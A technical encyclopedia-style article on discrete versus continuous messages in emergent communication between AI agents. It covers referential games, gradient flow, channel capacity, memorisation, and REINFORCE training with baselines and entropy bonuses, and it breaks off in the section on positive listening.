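# Discrete and continuous messages in emergent communication

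## Sender, receiver and message: the setting and the dispute

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers give several agents a shared task and a way to signal to each other, but no language. The signals mean nothing at the start and acquire a use through training. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described a signalling game in which one player describes an object and another has to pick it out from several options. Simulations with small, hand-built agents followed in the 1990s. *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), reports that the field began to grow quickly between 2016 and 2018, as researchers turned to agents that learn by trial and error.

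The designer of such a system has to choose whether a signal is a vector, a list of real numbers such as (0.31, −1.20, 0.07), or a symbol from a fixed list, like a word from a dictionary. Systems that send vectors are easier to train, but symbols look more like language. Symbols dominate the literature that Peters and colleagues reviewed. Their table of channel types lists 131 publications with discrete channels, 22 with continuous ones and 12 with both. They reviewed work on emergent *language*, though, so the count probably understates the work on vectors.

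### The referential game

The commonest task in that survey is the referential game, a direct descendant of Lewis's. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CtD*, give a compact formal version. One round goes like this:

1. A program draws *n* candidate objects at random, often images, and marks one of them as the target *t*.
2. The sender, a neural network, takes in the target and converts it into a vector, its encoding. A further part of the same network converts the encoding into a message *m*.
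3. The message crosses the channel. "Channel" here covers everything that fixes which messages the sender can send and what may alter them on the way.
4. The receiver, another neural network, takes in the message and all *n* candidates, with no mark on the target. It converts the message into a vector *z* and each candidate into a vector *u*ᵢ, then scores each candidate by the dot product *z*·*u*ᵢ (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The score is high when the two vectors point the same way.
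5. A function known as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the target:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot u_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(z \cdot u_i)}$$

With three candidates and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the target is the candidate that scored 2, the loss is 0.41. A receiver that ignored the message and gave each candidate equal probability would have a loss of 1.10.

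Training lowers the loss. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. After each batch of rounds, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from calculus, starting at the loss and working backwards through each step of the computation.

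The receiver's weights lie between the message and the loss, so backpropagation reaches them whatever the message looks like. The sender's weights lie on the far side of the message. For any one sender weight θ, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

and the difficulty with symbols comes from the last factor, the rate at which the message changes when the weight does.

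### Vectors, symbols and the blocked gradient

A continuous message is a vector *m* in ℝᵈ, where the designer chooses the length *d*. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) gives the standard definition of a discrete message as a finite sequence of symbols from a vocabulary *V* = {*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ}, which is a finite, non-empty set. A single symbol is a message of length one.

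A computer usually represents a symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. In a vocabulary of three, the second symbol is (0, 1, 0). Both kinds of message therefore reach the receiver as lists of numbers. But a sender of continuous messages can produce any point in a region of space, while a sender of single symbols can produce only *n* isolated points, one for each symbol in the vocabulary.

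To choose a symbol, the sender computes a score for each entry in the vocabulary. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *EGG*, a software toolkit for these games, describe the usual recipe: a softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the program draws a symbol accordingly. The simpler option is to take the symbol with the highest score, an operation known as argmax. Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and a small change in some weight raises the middle score by 0.1:

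$$m(2.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.5) = (1, 0, 0)$$
$$m(2.0,\ 1.1,\ 0.5) = (1, 0, 0)$$

The message has not changed, so its rate of change is 0/0.1 = 0. The same holds for every score and every nudge too small to change which score is highest. At an exact tie, the message jumps from one symbol to another and has no derivative. Havrylov and Titov (2017) make the same observation about argmax in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. Because the chain rule multiplies by the message's zero derivative, the sender's entire gradient is zero, however badly the game is going. If the sender had transmitted its three scores directly, as a continuous message, the middle entry would have moved from 1.0 to 1.1 and the receiver's error could have flowed back through it.

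Drawing the symbol at random still doesn't give a useful gradient, because the outcome is one of *n* isolated points. Every method for training discrete messages estimates a useful gradient where the exact calculation gives none.

### The split of 2016 and 2017

In May 2016 two groups put out deep-learning systems that took different routes. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, which uses vectors throughout. Each agent has a hidden vector *h*, its internal state, and at each communication step it receives the average of everyone else's:

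$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

where *J* is the number of agents. Averages are smooth, so backpropagation runs through the whole team.

One of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' tests was a simulated traffic junction where each car could see only the cells next to it. With their best network type, CommNet had a collision in 1.6% of simulations, compared with 8.4% for agents with discrete symbols and 9.4% for agents with no communication. On a harder layout of four linked junctions, the rates were 22.5% for CommNet, 28.2% for discrete symbols and 26.9% for no communication, but results varied by about six points between runs, so that ordering is uncertain. A bigger problem is that they could backpropagate through CommNet's vectors but had to train the symbols from reward, so the experiment changed both the message and the training method.

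Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents that would exchange bits once trained. Their better-performing method, DIAL, let agents pass real-valued messages during training and restricted messages to binary values afterwards. Later writers have classified DIAL both as continuous, which fits the training stage, and as discrete, which fits the stage after it. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, use it as their example of continuous communication. Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it the best-known way to learn discrete communication using gradients from other agents.

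In December 2016, *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used discrete symbols throughout. A sender saw two photographs, one of them the target, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver saw the same photographs in random order and chose one. The only training signal was a payoff to both agents of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. The agents succeeded 99 to 100% of the time.

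Havrylov and Titov replaced single symbols with sequences of up to 14 symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. They also made the game harder by showing the sender only the target and having the receiver find it among 128 images. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, used symbols outside the referential game. Their agents moved around a two-dimensional world and emitted a stream of symbols from a vocabulary of at most 20. Separate symbols came to stand for landmarks, actions and individual agents.

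### The case for symbols

One argument for symbols is about hardware. Foerster and colleagues had in mind cases such as robots that train together in a simulator, where communication is unrestricted, and then have to work over a discrete link with limited bandwidth. A digital link can carry a vector too, at 16 or 32 bits for each number, so this argument favours symbols only when the link can carry few bits.

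Another argument for discrete messages is that they could help agents communicate with people. Human language is discrete, and Lazaridou and Baroni argue that discrete symbols provide a scaffold for connecting the agents' code to it. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) describes the field's general aim as an artificial language that comes to resemble human language, and notes that agents with such a language could be used to interact with people. There is some early evidence that the connection can work. Lazaridou and colleagues alternated the game with a labelling exercise, in which the sender learned the conventional names of 100 kinds of object. They then showed people pairs of new images, each pair with the word the sender had produced. People picked the right image 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though most of the pairs contained nothing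 the sender had a name for. For example, the sender produced "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten participants chose correctly. But the readable words came from the labelling exercise, and discrete symbols only gave the researchers something to attach them to.

People who study how language evolved have their own reason to prefer discrete messages. A vector that links two networks is mathematically just another layer in a single larger network, as Lazaridou and Baroni point out, and it effectively gives each agent access to the other's internal states. Human speakers have no such access. When agents exchange symbols and learn only from reward, each has to treat the other as part of its environment, and on this view this makes the simulation genuinely multi-agent. But that also depends on how the agents are trained, which weakens the argument for discrete messages. Havrylov and Titov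 used discrete messages but trained the sender with a smooth substitute for the symbol, which lets the receiver's gradients flow back into the sender.

Finally, discrete messages are easier to inspect, at least in the sense that a researcher can list them all, which is impossible with continuous vectors. Kharitonov and colleagues trained a sender to describe handwritten digits in messages of up to two symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and a receiver to redraw the digit. They then fed the receiver all 100 possible messages and looked at the pictures it drew. The first symbol mostly determined which digit appeared. The second sometimes had no effect and sometimes set the style, and in one case it set the angle of a handwritten 1.

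Many researchers also hope that a narrow discrete channel will push agents towards a compositional language, in which parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning. Carmeli and colleagues call this a key assumption of the field and argue that discreteness alone isn't enough to produce such a language.

### The case for vectors

The case for vectors is mostly practical. A vector can carry far more information than a symbol of similar size, and the agents can be trained with ordinary backpropagation. Carmeli and colleagues therefore treat continuous messages as a way to estimate the best accuracy a system could reach, but do not expect a language to emerge from them.

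Continuous messages should make training much easier because gradients can pass through them. Suppose instead that the agents learn only from reward, and the sender happens to emit a useful symbol. The sender earns nothing unless the receiver already responds correctly, but the receiver has no reason to do so until the sender uses the symbol consistently. Foerster and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle, since rewards are rare when two behaviours must match by chance. A gradient through the message avoids much of this problem. The reward is one number for the whole round, while the gradient has an entry for every component of the message, indicating how to change that component to reduce the receiver's error. Reviewing results up to 2020, Lazaridou and Baroni concluded that continuous communication systematically improved coordination, whereas discrete communication did not do so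 consistently as environments became more complex.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues accept the complaint that vectors fuse the agents into one network. They write that in a fully cooperative team, it makes no difference whether each agent has its own controller or all of them are parts of a larger one. That seems right if the goal is to get cars across a junction safely. But if the goal is to learn how separate speakers arrive at a shared code, treating the agents as one network removes the separation being studied. Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement because it is about what to study.

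### Three questions that people run together

Much of the confusion about discrete and continuous messages comes from treating three questions as one: how much information a message can carry, how well the agents can learn to use it, and whether a person can read it.

A code with few symbols is easy to list but can still be hard to interpret. In the first experiments of Lazaridou and colleagues, half of the senders settled on two symbols, even when 100 were available, and still reached 99% success over photographs of 463 kinds of object. The best description the researchers could give of this code was a noisy division into living and non-living things. Some vector messages, meanwhile, can be interpreted. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found clusters of CommNet messages that matched particular positions of cars at the junction.

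The kind of message also does not determine how hard training will be. Havrylov and Titov used two methods to train agents that sent discrete sequences, and learning from reward usually took about five times as many updates as learning through a smooth approximation of the discrete symbols.

A recent experiment separates the three questions more cleanly than the early work did. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) had four senders watch parts of a video of two colliding balls. A receiver compared two collisions and judged which had the higher mass ratio and which the higher elasticity. One version used discrete symbols and the other used vectors with the same total of 40 numbers, and their accuracy was similar. To test how neatly the messages were organised, Kaszyński blanked out one block of the message at a time and measured how far the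 damage was limited to a single physical property. Discrete messages scored modestly higher on this measure, at 0.807 compared with 0.722 for continuous ones.

Five of the 20 continuous runs collapsed into degenerate messages, while none of the discrete runs did. This was surprising because vectors are supposed to have the advantage in training. However, the result comes from one task with an unusual training scheme, which repeatedly replaces the receivers with untrained ones. The continuous version also used the discrete system's settings, so some of the collapses might disappear with settings chosen for vectors.

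## How much information each kind of message can carry

Kaszyński compared discrete and continuous messages that were both 40 numbers long but could carry very different amounts of information. The discrete message consisted of eight symbols, each a one-hot vector of length five, which allows 5⁸, or about 390,000, different messages (about 18.6 bits). A vector of 40 32-bit floating-point numbers can take up to 2¹²⁸⁰ different values (1,280 bits).

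### From messages to bits

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a message can carry through it. If *m* is the message sent and *r* is what arrives, then

$$C = \max_{p(m)} \left[ H(m) - H(m \mid r) \right]$$

Here *H*(*m*) is the entropy of the message, which measures how uncertain the receiver is about it beforehand, and *H*(*m* | *r*) is the uncertainty that remains after *r* arrives. The difference between them is the mutual information of *m* and *r*. The maximum runs over all the ways in which the sender could distribute its messages. For discrete messages the entropy is

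$$H(m) = -\sum_m p(m) \log_2 p(m)$$

If a discrete channel delivers every symbol intact, no uncertainty remains about what was sent, so the second term is zero. The entropy is largest when the sender uses all its symbols equally often. With *K* symbols, each then has probability 1/*K*, and the capacity is log₂ *K* bits. A sequence of *L* symbols from a vocabulary of size *V* allows *V*ᴸ different messages, so its capacity is log₂ *V*ᴸ = *L* log₂ *V* bits.

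A real number received with perfect precision has no such limit, since its decimal places could encode a message of any length. But computers store real numbers with limited precision, usually in 32 bits, so a vector of *d* numbers has a nominal capacity of 32*d* bits. The agents could use all of that capacity only if the receiver reacted differently to two vectors that differ only in the last binary digit of one entry.

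Noise lowers the limit much further. Suppose the channel adds random noise to each number, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance *N*, and let *S* be the variance of the numbers the sender transmits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about *r* minus the uncertainty about *r* once *m* is known, and the noise accounts for all of the latter. A Gaussian variable with variance *v* has an entropy of ½ log₂(2π*ev*), and no other variable with that variance has more. The received number has variance *S* + *N*, so the capacity per number is

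$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\big(2\pi e(S+N)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e N) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

*S*/*N* is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise on each entry is independent, a vector of *d* numbers carries *d* times as much as a single number. The formula assumes a cap on *S*. Without one, a sender can learn to transmit ever larger numbers until the noise hardly matters. A designer who adds noise to limit the channel therefore also has to limit the magnitude of the vectors.

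### Naming one of 10,000 objects

Suppose a sender has to name one of 10,000 equally likely objects, with no help from context. That takes log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits.

| Message | Calculation | Capacity in bits | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol out of 100 | log₂ 100 | 6.6 | No |
| Six symbols out of 10 | 6 × log₂ 10 | 19.9 | Yes |
| Eight 32-bit numbers, no noise | 8 × 32 | 256 (nominal) | Yes |
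| Eight numbers, signal-to-noise ratio of 4 | 8 × ½ log₂ 5 | 9.3 | No |

The last two rows both describe continuous vectors of the same length. The noisy vector can carry about 5⁴ = 625 reliably distinguishable messages, fewer than the 1,000 possible with three symbols from an alphabet of ten. If the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 4 to 9, the vector's capacity rises to about 13.3 bits. These figures are optimistic because Shannon's limit assumes codes that spread information over many uses of the channel, and a single vector of eight numbers would produce more errors.

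How much information gets through therefore depends on noise and precision, not only on whether the channel is continuous. A designer can also narrow a continuous channel by rounding each of the eight numbers to one of four levels, which leaves 16 bits.

Naming one object out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits. A referential game can require less, because the receiver only has to tell the target from the other candidates. If only two of the 10,000 objects are candidates, a code with a few hundred messages will usually distinguish them.

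### Capacity that agents leave unused

Trained agents often use far less capacity than they have. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments, senders that settled on two of the 100 available symbols transmitted at most one bit per message, although each message could have carried 6.6 bits.

Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, measured how close agents come to sending the minimum information a task requires. The sender saw an eight-bit number, and the receiver saw some of the bits and had to output all eight. The sender chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024, which gave it 10 bits, enough to transmit the whole number. But whenever the receiver lacked at least one bit, the entropy of the messages stayed close to the number of missing bits. The pattern held when the agents had to classify images of two handwritten digits, and changing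 the vocabulary size made little difference. These results come only from successful runs, which were about a fifth of those trained purely from reward on the number task.

A message can carry information that the receiver doesn't use. When Kharitonov and colleagues let the receiver see the whole number, the sender's messages still depended on the number. Shuffling those messages at random between rounds barely changed performance, so the receiver had been ignoring them.

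Much larger vocabularies also go partly unused. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) searched many settings of a signalling game for the languages that best prepared a small language model to learn human languages. The best came from senders that had about 10,000 symbols available and used about 1,000 of them after training. Vocabularies well under 100 are common in the field. Boldt and Mortensen recommend 10,000, partly because a tiny vocabulary cannot reproduce the long tail of rare words in human languages.

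In practice, agents learn badly when a designer gives them exactly as many messages as they need. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020), a sender described objects with two to four attributes and a receiver had to reconstruct them. In the settings with at least 625 possible objects, the smallest channel in which any run succeeded had on average 5.9 times as many messages as objects, or roughly 2.6 bits more than the minimum.

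Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, found a similar problem with language models as the agents. Two copies of GPT-5.4-mini played a referential game with eight objects, four of which were candidates in each round. The models' weights were fixed, so they could adapt only by consulting a record of the last 20 rounds and, in some versions, a private notebook. The table gives their average accuracy in the last 50 of 200 rounds, where guessing would score 0.25.

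| Available messages | With a notebook | Without a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

With eight messages for eight objects, an early mistake in which two objects share a message is hard to repair, because the agents have to find the one unused message and agree on what it will mean. With 25 messages, the sender can move one of the objects to any unused message. The drop at 64 messages for agents without a notebook is less certain, because it rests on three runs and could be due to chance. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that a record of 20 rounds contains too few examples of each message when there are so many, but a record of 40 rounds didn't help in the one run they tried.

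A narrow channel can also lead the receiver to ignore messages. In *Infinite use of finite means*, Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020) had a sender pass instructions such as "push a red circle" to an agent moving around a grid. As the number of possible instructions grew, the sender had trouble finding an unambiguous code. The receiver then either ignored the messages or learned a fixed sequence of moves that earned a small reward, and neither behaviour gave the sender useful feedback. Hazra and colleagues kept the channel narrow but added rewards for informative messages and for messages that influenced the receiver's actions.

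### Does spare capacity lead to memorising?

The main argument for narrow channels is that spare capacity could let agents memorise. Suppose they train on blue triangles and red circles and then must communicate about blue circles. With enough messages, the sender can give every object in training its own arbitrary code, and the receiver can memorise the codes. The agents would score perfectly in training but have no code for a blue circle. A compositional code, with one part for colour and another for shape, would cover it, and a narrow channel is supposed to favour such a code.

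Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, explained why limiting the width of the channel can't by itself prevent agents from memorising the training set. A channel with *l* bits allows 2ˡ messages, so *l* must be at least log₂ of the number of possible objects to give each one its own message. Because the training objects are a subset of the possible ones, any channel that wide is also wide enough to memorise the training set. Limiting the size of the networks might prevent memorising. With five colours and five shapes, a lookup table needs 25 entries, while a compositional code needs only ten. The compositional code needs more bits, however, because it uses three for colour and three for shape, while five bits are enough to number all 25 combinations.

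One experiment used objects with six properties of ten values each, which gives a million combinations. Giving each combination its own number takes 20 bits, while a code with a separate four-bit block for each property takes 24. The experiment varied both the channel's capacity, from 19 to 25 bits, and the number of weights in the networks. No model solved the task with 20 bits or fewer. With 22 bits or more, networks with more than about 366,000 weights almost always learned a code that also worked for new combinations.

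The networks rarely memorised the training data. One run with 24 bits and about 971,000 weights scored 100% on the training data and 0% on the validation data, and a run with 23 bits showed a similar pattern. Resnick and colleagues had expected memorising to become common above some network size, but they found no such size in tests of up to about 1.5 million weights. They suspect that the large number of training examples almost forced the networks to generalise.

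Chaabouni and colleagues also found no harm from a channel with far more messages than objects. The range of objects mattered instead. Accuracy on unseen combinations had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the number of possible objects, but only 0.14 with channel capacity. In one test, they kept the channel the same and sampled 10,000 objects from increasingly large sets of combinations. Accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7% when the sample covered every combination to 22.8% when it covered a quarter of them.

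Kharitonov and colleagues provide better evidence that a discrete channel limits memorising. They trained agents to sort digit images into ten classes after assigning all the labels at random, so the agents could succeed only by memorising. With a continuous channel, the agents fitted the random labels almost perfectly within 150 passes through the data. With a discrete channel and a fixed vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, the result depended on temperature, the setting that controls how close the messages are to one-hot vectors during training. Accuracy on the training data reached about 80% after 200 passes at a temperature of 10, where messages are far from one-hot, but stayed well below 20% at a temperature of 1.

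Another version passed the sender's scores through a softmax but left out the random noise used in the discrete channel. It memorised as easily as the ordinary continuous one. The noise therefore seems to be a large part of why the discrete channel memorised less easily, as the capacity formula would suggest. This also helps to reconcile the results with those of Chaabouni and colleagues, since the number of symbols available can be a poor guide to how much information the sender and receiver can coordinate on during training.

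Other work also suggests that factors besides channel size matter. *Emergent Communication* (2022), on overfitting in Lewis's games, splits the training loss into one part for how well messages identify objects and another for how well the sender and receiver adapt to each other. In the standard setting, only the second part overfitted substantially. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that networks with smaller hidden layers developed more regular languages, which fits the idea that network capacity matters.

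The layout of a message can affect accuracy even when capacity is fixed. In another of Kaszyński's experiments, two senders watched a ball slide down a ramp and bounce, and a receiver had to compare the elasticity and friction of two balls. Each sender had either one symbol with 25 options or two symbols with five options each, which is 4.6 bits either way. On unseen combinations of the two properties, accuracy was 71.2% with the single symbol. The two-symbol runs averaged 79.3% when each position had come to specialise in one property and 75.9% when it hadn't.

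### Three message formats on three tasks

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, compared formats directly in teams of agents. Each agent sent its message to the whole team in one of three forms:

- a continuous message of *b* real numbers
- a bit string of *b* zeros and ones, which allows 2ᵇ messages
- a one-hot vector with *b* entries, which allows only *b* messages

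The bandwidth *b* is the number of entries in a message, not the number of bits it can carry. With 32 entries, a one-hot vector can carry at most 5 bits, a bit string at most 32, and a continuous message nominally 1,024, or 32 per entry.

In Pulling Levers, the program drew five agents from a pool of 20 or 100, and each had to choose one of five levers without knowing the others' choices. The reward was the share of levers that at least one agent pulled. Random choices give an average reward of 0.67. Continuous messages did best, and their length made little difference. Discrete messages generally did better with a larger vocabulary, and 32-bit strings came closest to the continuous result.

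The discrete agents probably fell short because they had trouble learning a good code, or learning how to act on it. Li and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the limited capacity of discrete messages, but a one-hot vector with 32 entries can carry everything an agent had to share. Each agent observed only its own identity number, which with 20 participants amounts to at most 4.3 bits.

In Predator-Prey, four predators hunted four prey on a 7 × 7 grid. The predators could not see each other, and at least two had to be next to a prey animal to catch it. A predator that tried alone received a penalty. Continuous messages again did best overall, but 32-bit strings matched them. One-hot vectors did slightly better than bit strings with the same number of possible messages. Every discrete format clearly beat no communication.

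The results were different in Multi-Walker, where three two-legged robots carry a package together. One-hot messages performed about as well as continuous ones, and did best with 32 symbols. Bit strings did worse, and their results became worse and more variable as the strings got longer. Continuous messages worked best with 16 numbers and did badly with only four.

Agents using one-hot messages performed worse in both Pulling Levers and Multi-Walker when the vocabulary grew beyond 128 symbols. In Multi-Walker, robots with a vocabulary of 256 did worse than robots with no communication. Lack of capacity can't explain this, because going from 128 to 256 symbols raises capacity from 7 bits to 8. Li and colleagues conclude that overly large bandwidths harm learning, but they didn't test why. One plausible reason is that each symbol comes up less often in a larger vocabulary, so the agents get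 less practice with it. 128 symbols is not a general ceiling, given Boldt and Mortensen's results with 10,000 symbols in a simpler game and with a different training method.

The comparison is also complicated because even the teams with discrete messages had a small continuous channel. Each agent received a weighted sum of the team's messages, and the weights themselves as a separate input. These weights were real numbers that depended partly on what the other agents observed. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned weights with equal ones in Predator-Prey, performance fell much more with discrete messages than with continuous ones. They suggest that continuous messages could make up for the missing weights because they carry more information. But the result would be the same if the discrete teams had been relying on the weights as a channel.

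Li and colleagues also used probes, small models trained to predict an agent's action from a message, to estimate how much of the channel the agents used in Predator-Prey. From an agent's own message, the probes generally predicted best when messages were continuous and worst when they were one-hot vectors, but 32-bit strings gave better predictions than continuous messages. From the messages an agent received, the probes predicted best when messages were continuous, with bit strings close behind.

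Finally, they let a person choose messages for one of the four predators from the 16 possible four-bit strings. They first recorded trained agents' observations and the message sent with each one. An algorithm placed these observations on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and each point carried the colour and label of its message. Observations in the same cluster tended to have the same message. During the game, the program placed the predator's current observation on the map, and the person picked the message that looked most likely there.

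The team did slightly worse with the person's choices than with the network's own, but better than with random messages. The human result is an average over only 20 episodes, against 200 for each of the others. The person only had to read the most common label in a neighbourhood of the map, which is possible without knowing what any message means, though Li and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration that discrete messages are interpretable. The method also depends on a short list of messages, whereas the 32-bit strings that matched continuous messages in the same game allow more than four billion.

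## Learning discrete messages from reward: the REINFORCE estimator

A small change in the sender's scores usually leaves its top-scoring symbol unchanged, which is why the exact gradient is zero, but it does change the probability of each symbol. In REINFORCE, a method Ronald Williams published in 1992, the program draws a message using those probabilities, plays the round, and adjusts the sender's weights according to the reward. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the underlying formula to several groups in the 1960s.

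### Deriving the estimator

For a given target, let *p*(*m*) be the probability that the sender transmits message *m*, and let *L*(*m*) be the loss when the receiver acts on it. The expected loss is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_m p(m)\, L(m)$$

where θ is one of the sender's weights. Once the message is fixed, the loss no longer depends on θ, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_m L(m)\, \frac{\partial p(m)}{\partial \theta}$$

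This is exact, but the sum runs over every possible message, and the program would have to try them all. The derivative of a logarithm gives a way round this. Since ∂ log *p*/∂θ = (1/*p*) ∂*p*/∂θ, the last factor equals *p*(*m*) ∂ log *p*(*m*)/∂θ, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_m p(m)\, L(m)\, \frac{\partial \log p(m)}{\partial \theta}$$

The right-hand side is now an average over messages drawn from the sender's distribution, so the program can draw one message and use *L*(*m*) ∂ log *p*(*m*)/∂θ as its estimate of the gradient. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true gradient.

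The estimator needs only the number *L*(*m*) from the receiver. It does not use the derivative of the loss with respect to the message, which has no useful value when the message consists of discrete symbols. If a reward *R* replaces the loss, training moves the weights in the direction of *R*(*m*) ∂ log *p*(*m*)/∂θ, because a reward is maximized rather than minimized.

### Noise, and how a baseline removes it

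Suppose a sender picks A or B with probability one half each, and A earns a reward of 11 and B a reward of 10. Let θ be the logit, the score that sets the probability of A through *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−θ). The expected reward is 10 + *p*, and its derivative with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25. The estimates from single draws look nothing like that:

| Message drawn | Reward | ∂ log *p*/∂θ | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting 10.5 |
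|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 10 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.25 |

Without the subtraction, each draw produces a large update towards whichever message the sender picked. The updates for the two messages mostly cancel on average, so the true gradient is small. The gradient estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of 5.25, so it would take 441 draws to reduce the standard error of the average to the size of the gradient.

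The number subtracted is called a baseline. It adds no bias, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_m p(m)\, \frac{\partial \log p(m)}{\partial \theta} = \sum_m \frac{\partial p(m)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, 1 = 0$$

Any baseline that doesn't depend on the message drawn is therefore allowed. *Collective is different* (2025) gives the constant that minimises the variance, a weighted average of the rewards:

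$$b^* = \frac{E[R\, s^2]}{E[s^2]}, \qquad s = \frac{\partial \log p(m)}{\partial \theta}$$

In the example, *s*² is 0.25 for both messages, so the best baseline is the average reward, 10.5. If the sender picked A 90% of the time, the best baseline would be 10.1, while the average reward would be 10.9.

Most systems use some form of average reward anyway, because it takes little computation. In a code-guessing game, *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (Villanger and Bojesen, 2023) updated the baseline after each batch to 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times the batch's average reward. In the paper's second game, a negotiation, learning was unstable until a separate network was trained to predict the reward. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) drew four messages for every input and compared each message's reward with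 the average of the four. This also removes differences in difficulty between inputs, which a running average over all inputs does not.

### Many possible messages and a moving receiver

Baselines help less with long messages. Suppose the sender writes 17 symbols, each A or B with equal probability, and every A is worth one point more than a B. The learning algorithm receives only the total score. The true gradient for each symbol's logit is still 0.25, but each estimate now also varies with the other 16 symbols. Even with the best baseline, the estimate's standard deviation is 1, four times the gradient.

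That case is easy because each symbol earns its own point. Symbols often matter only in combination, and then the problem is the number of possible messages, which is *V*ᴸ for *L* symbols from a vocabulary of size *V*. Capone's sender writes eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32, which allows about 1.1 trillion messages. If only one of them earned a reward of 1 and all the others earned 0, a sender choosing at random would almost never produce it, and nearly every estimate would be zero.

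The receiver is learning at the same time, which makes the problem worse. The derivation treats *L*(*m*) as fixed, so the estimate is unbiased only for the receiver as it is in that round. If the receiver later treats B the way it used to treat A, the sender's earlier updates were in the wrong direction for the new receiver.

The agents can also stay stuck in the deadlock described earlier, in which the receiver ignores uninformative messages and the sender's true gradient is therefore zero. This deadlock often persists even when one agent starts to use the channel slightly. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. When the receiver has a single best action without any message, a nearly random sender's messages carry too little information to make another action better, so the receiver is still right to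 ignore them.

### Entropy bonuses

A sender can also settle too early on whichever message happened to do well first. To keep it trying other messages, designers usually add an entropy bonus λ*H* to the quantity being maximised, where *H* is the entropy of the sender's distribution over messages for a given input and λ is a weight they choose.

The entropy bonus needs a carefully chosen weight. In the number-guessing game described earlier, Kharitonov and colleagues found that a small bonus was crucial for success, while a large one prevented the agents from communicating at all. Eccles and colleagues point out that the bonus also pushes the sender towards random messages, which a receiver should ignore. Capone used no bonus, only a penalty that applies when entropy falls below a low threshold.

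### Pushing agents to signal and to listen

Eccles and colleagues dealt more directly with the problem of agents ignoring the channel, by adding one term to the sender's loss and another to the receiver's. These terms are often called rewards, even though each agent can differentiate its own term exactly from its own probabilities, without waiting for a round to succeed by chance.

The sender's term, for *positive signalling*, encourages different messages in different situations. The natural target is the mutual information between the message and what the sender has seen, *x*:

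$$I(m; x) = H(\bar{p}) - E_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here *p̄* is the sender's message distribution averaged over all situations. The information is highest when the sender uses all messages equally often overall but always the same one in a given situation. Maximising it directly worked badly, probably because the gradient becomes infinite as the sender approaches certainty. Eccles and colleagues instead minimised

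$$-\lambda H(\bar{p}) + E_x\Big[\big(H(p(\cdot \mid x)) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2\Big]$$

with a target of about half the maximum entropy, which leaves room for exploration.

The receiver's term, for *positive listening*, favours a large difference between the receiver's action probabilities with the messages and an estimate of those probabilities without them.

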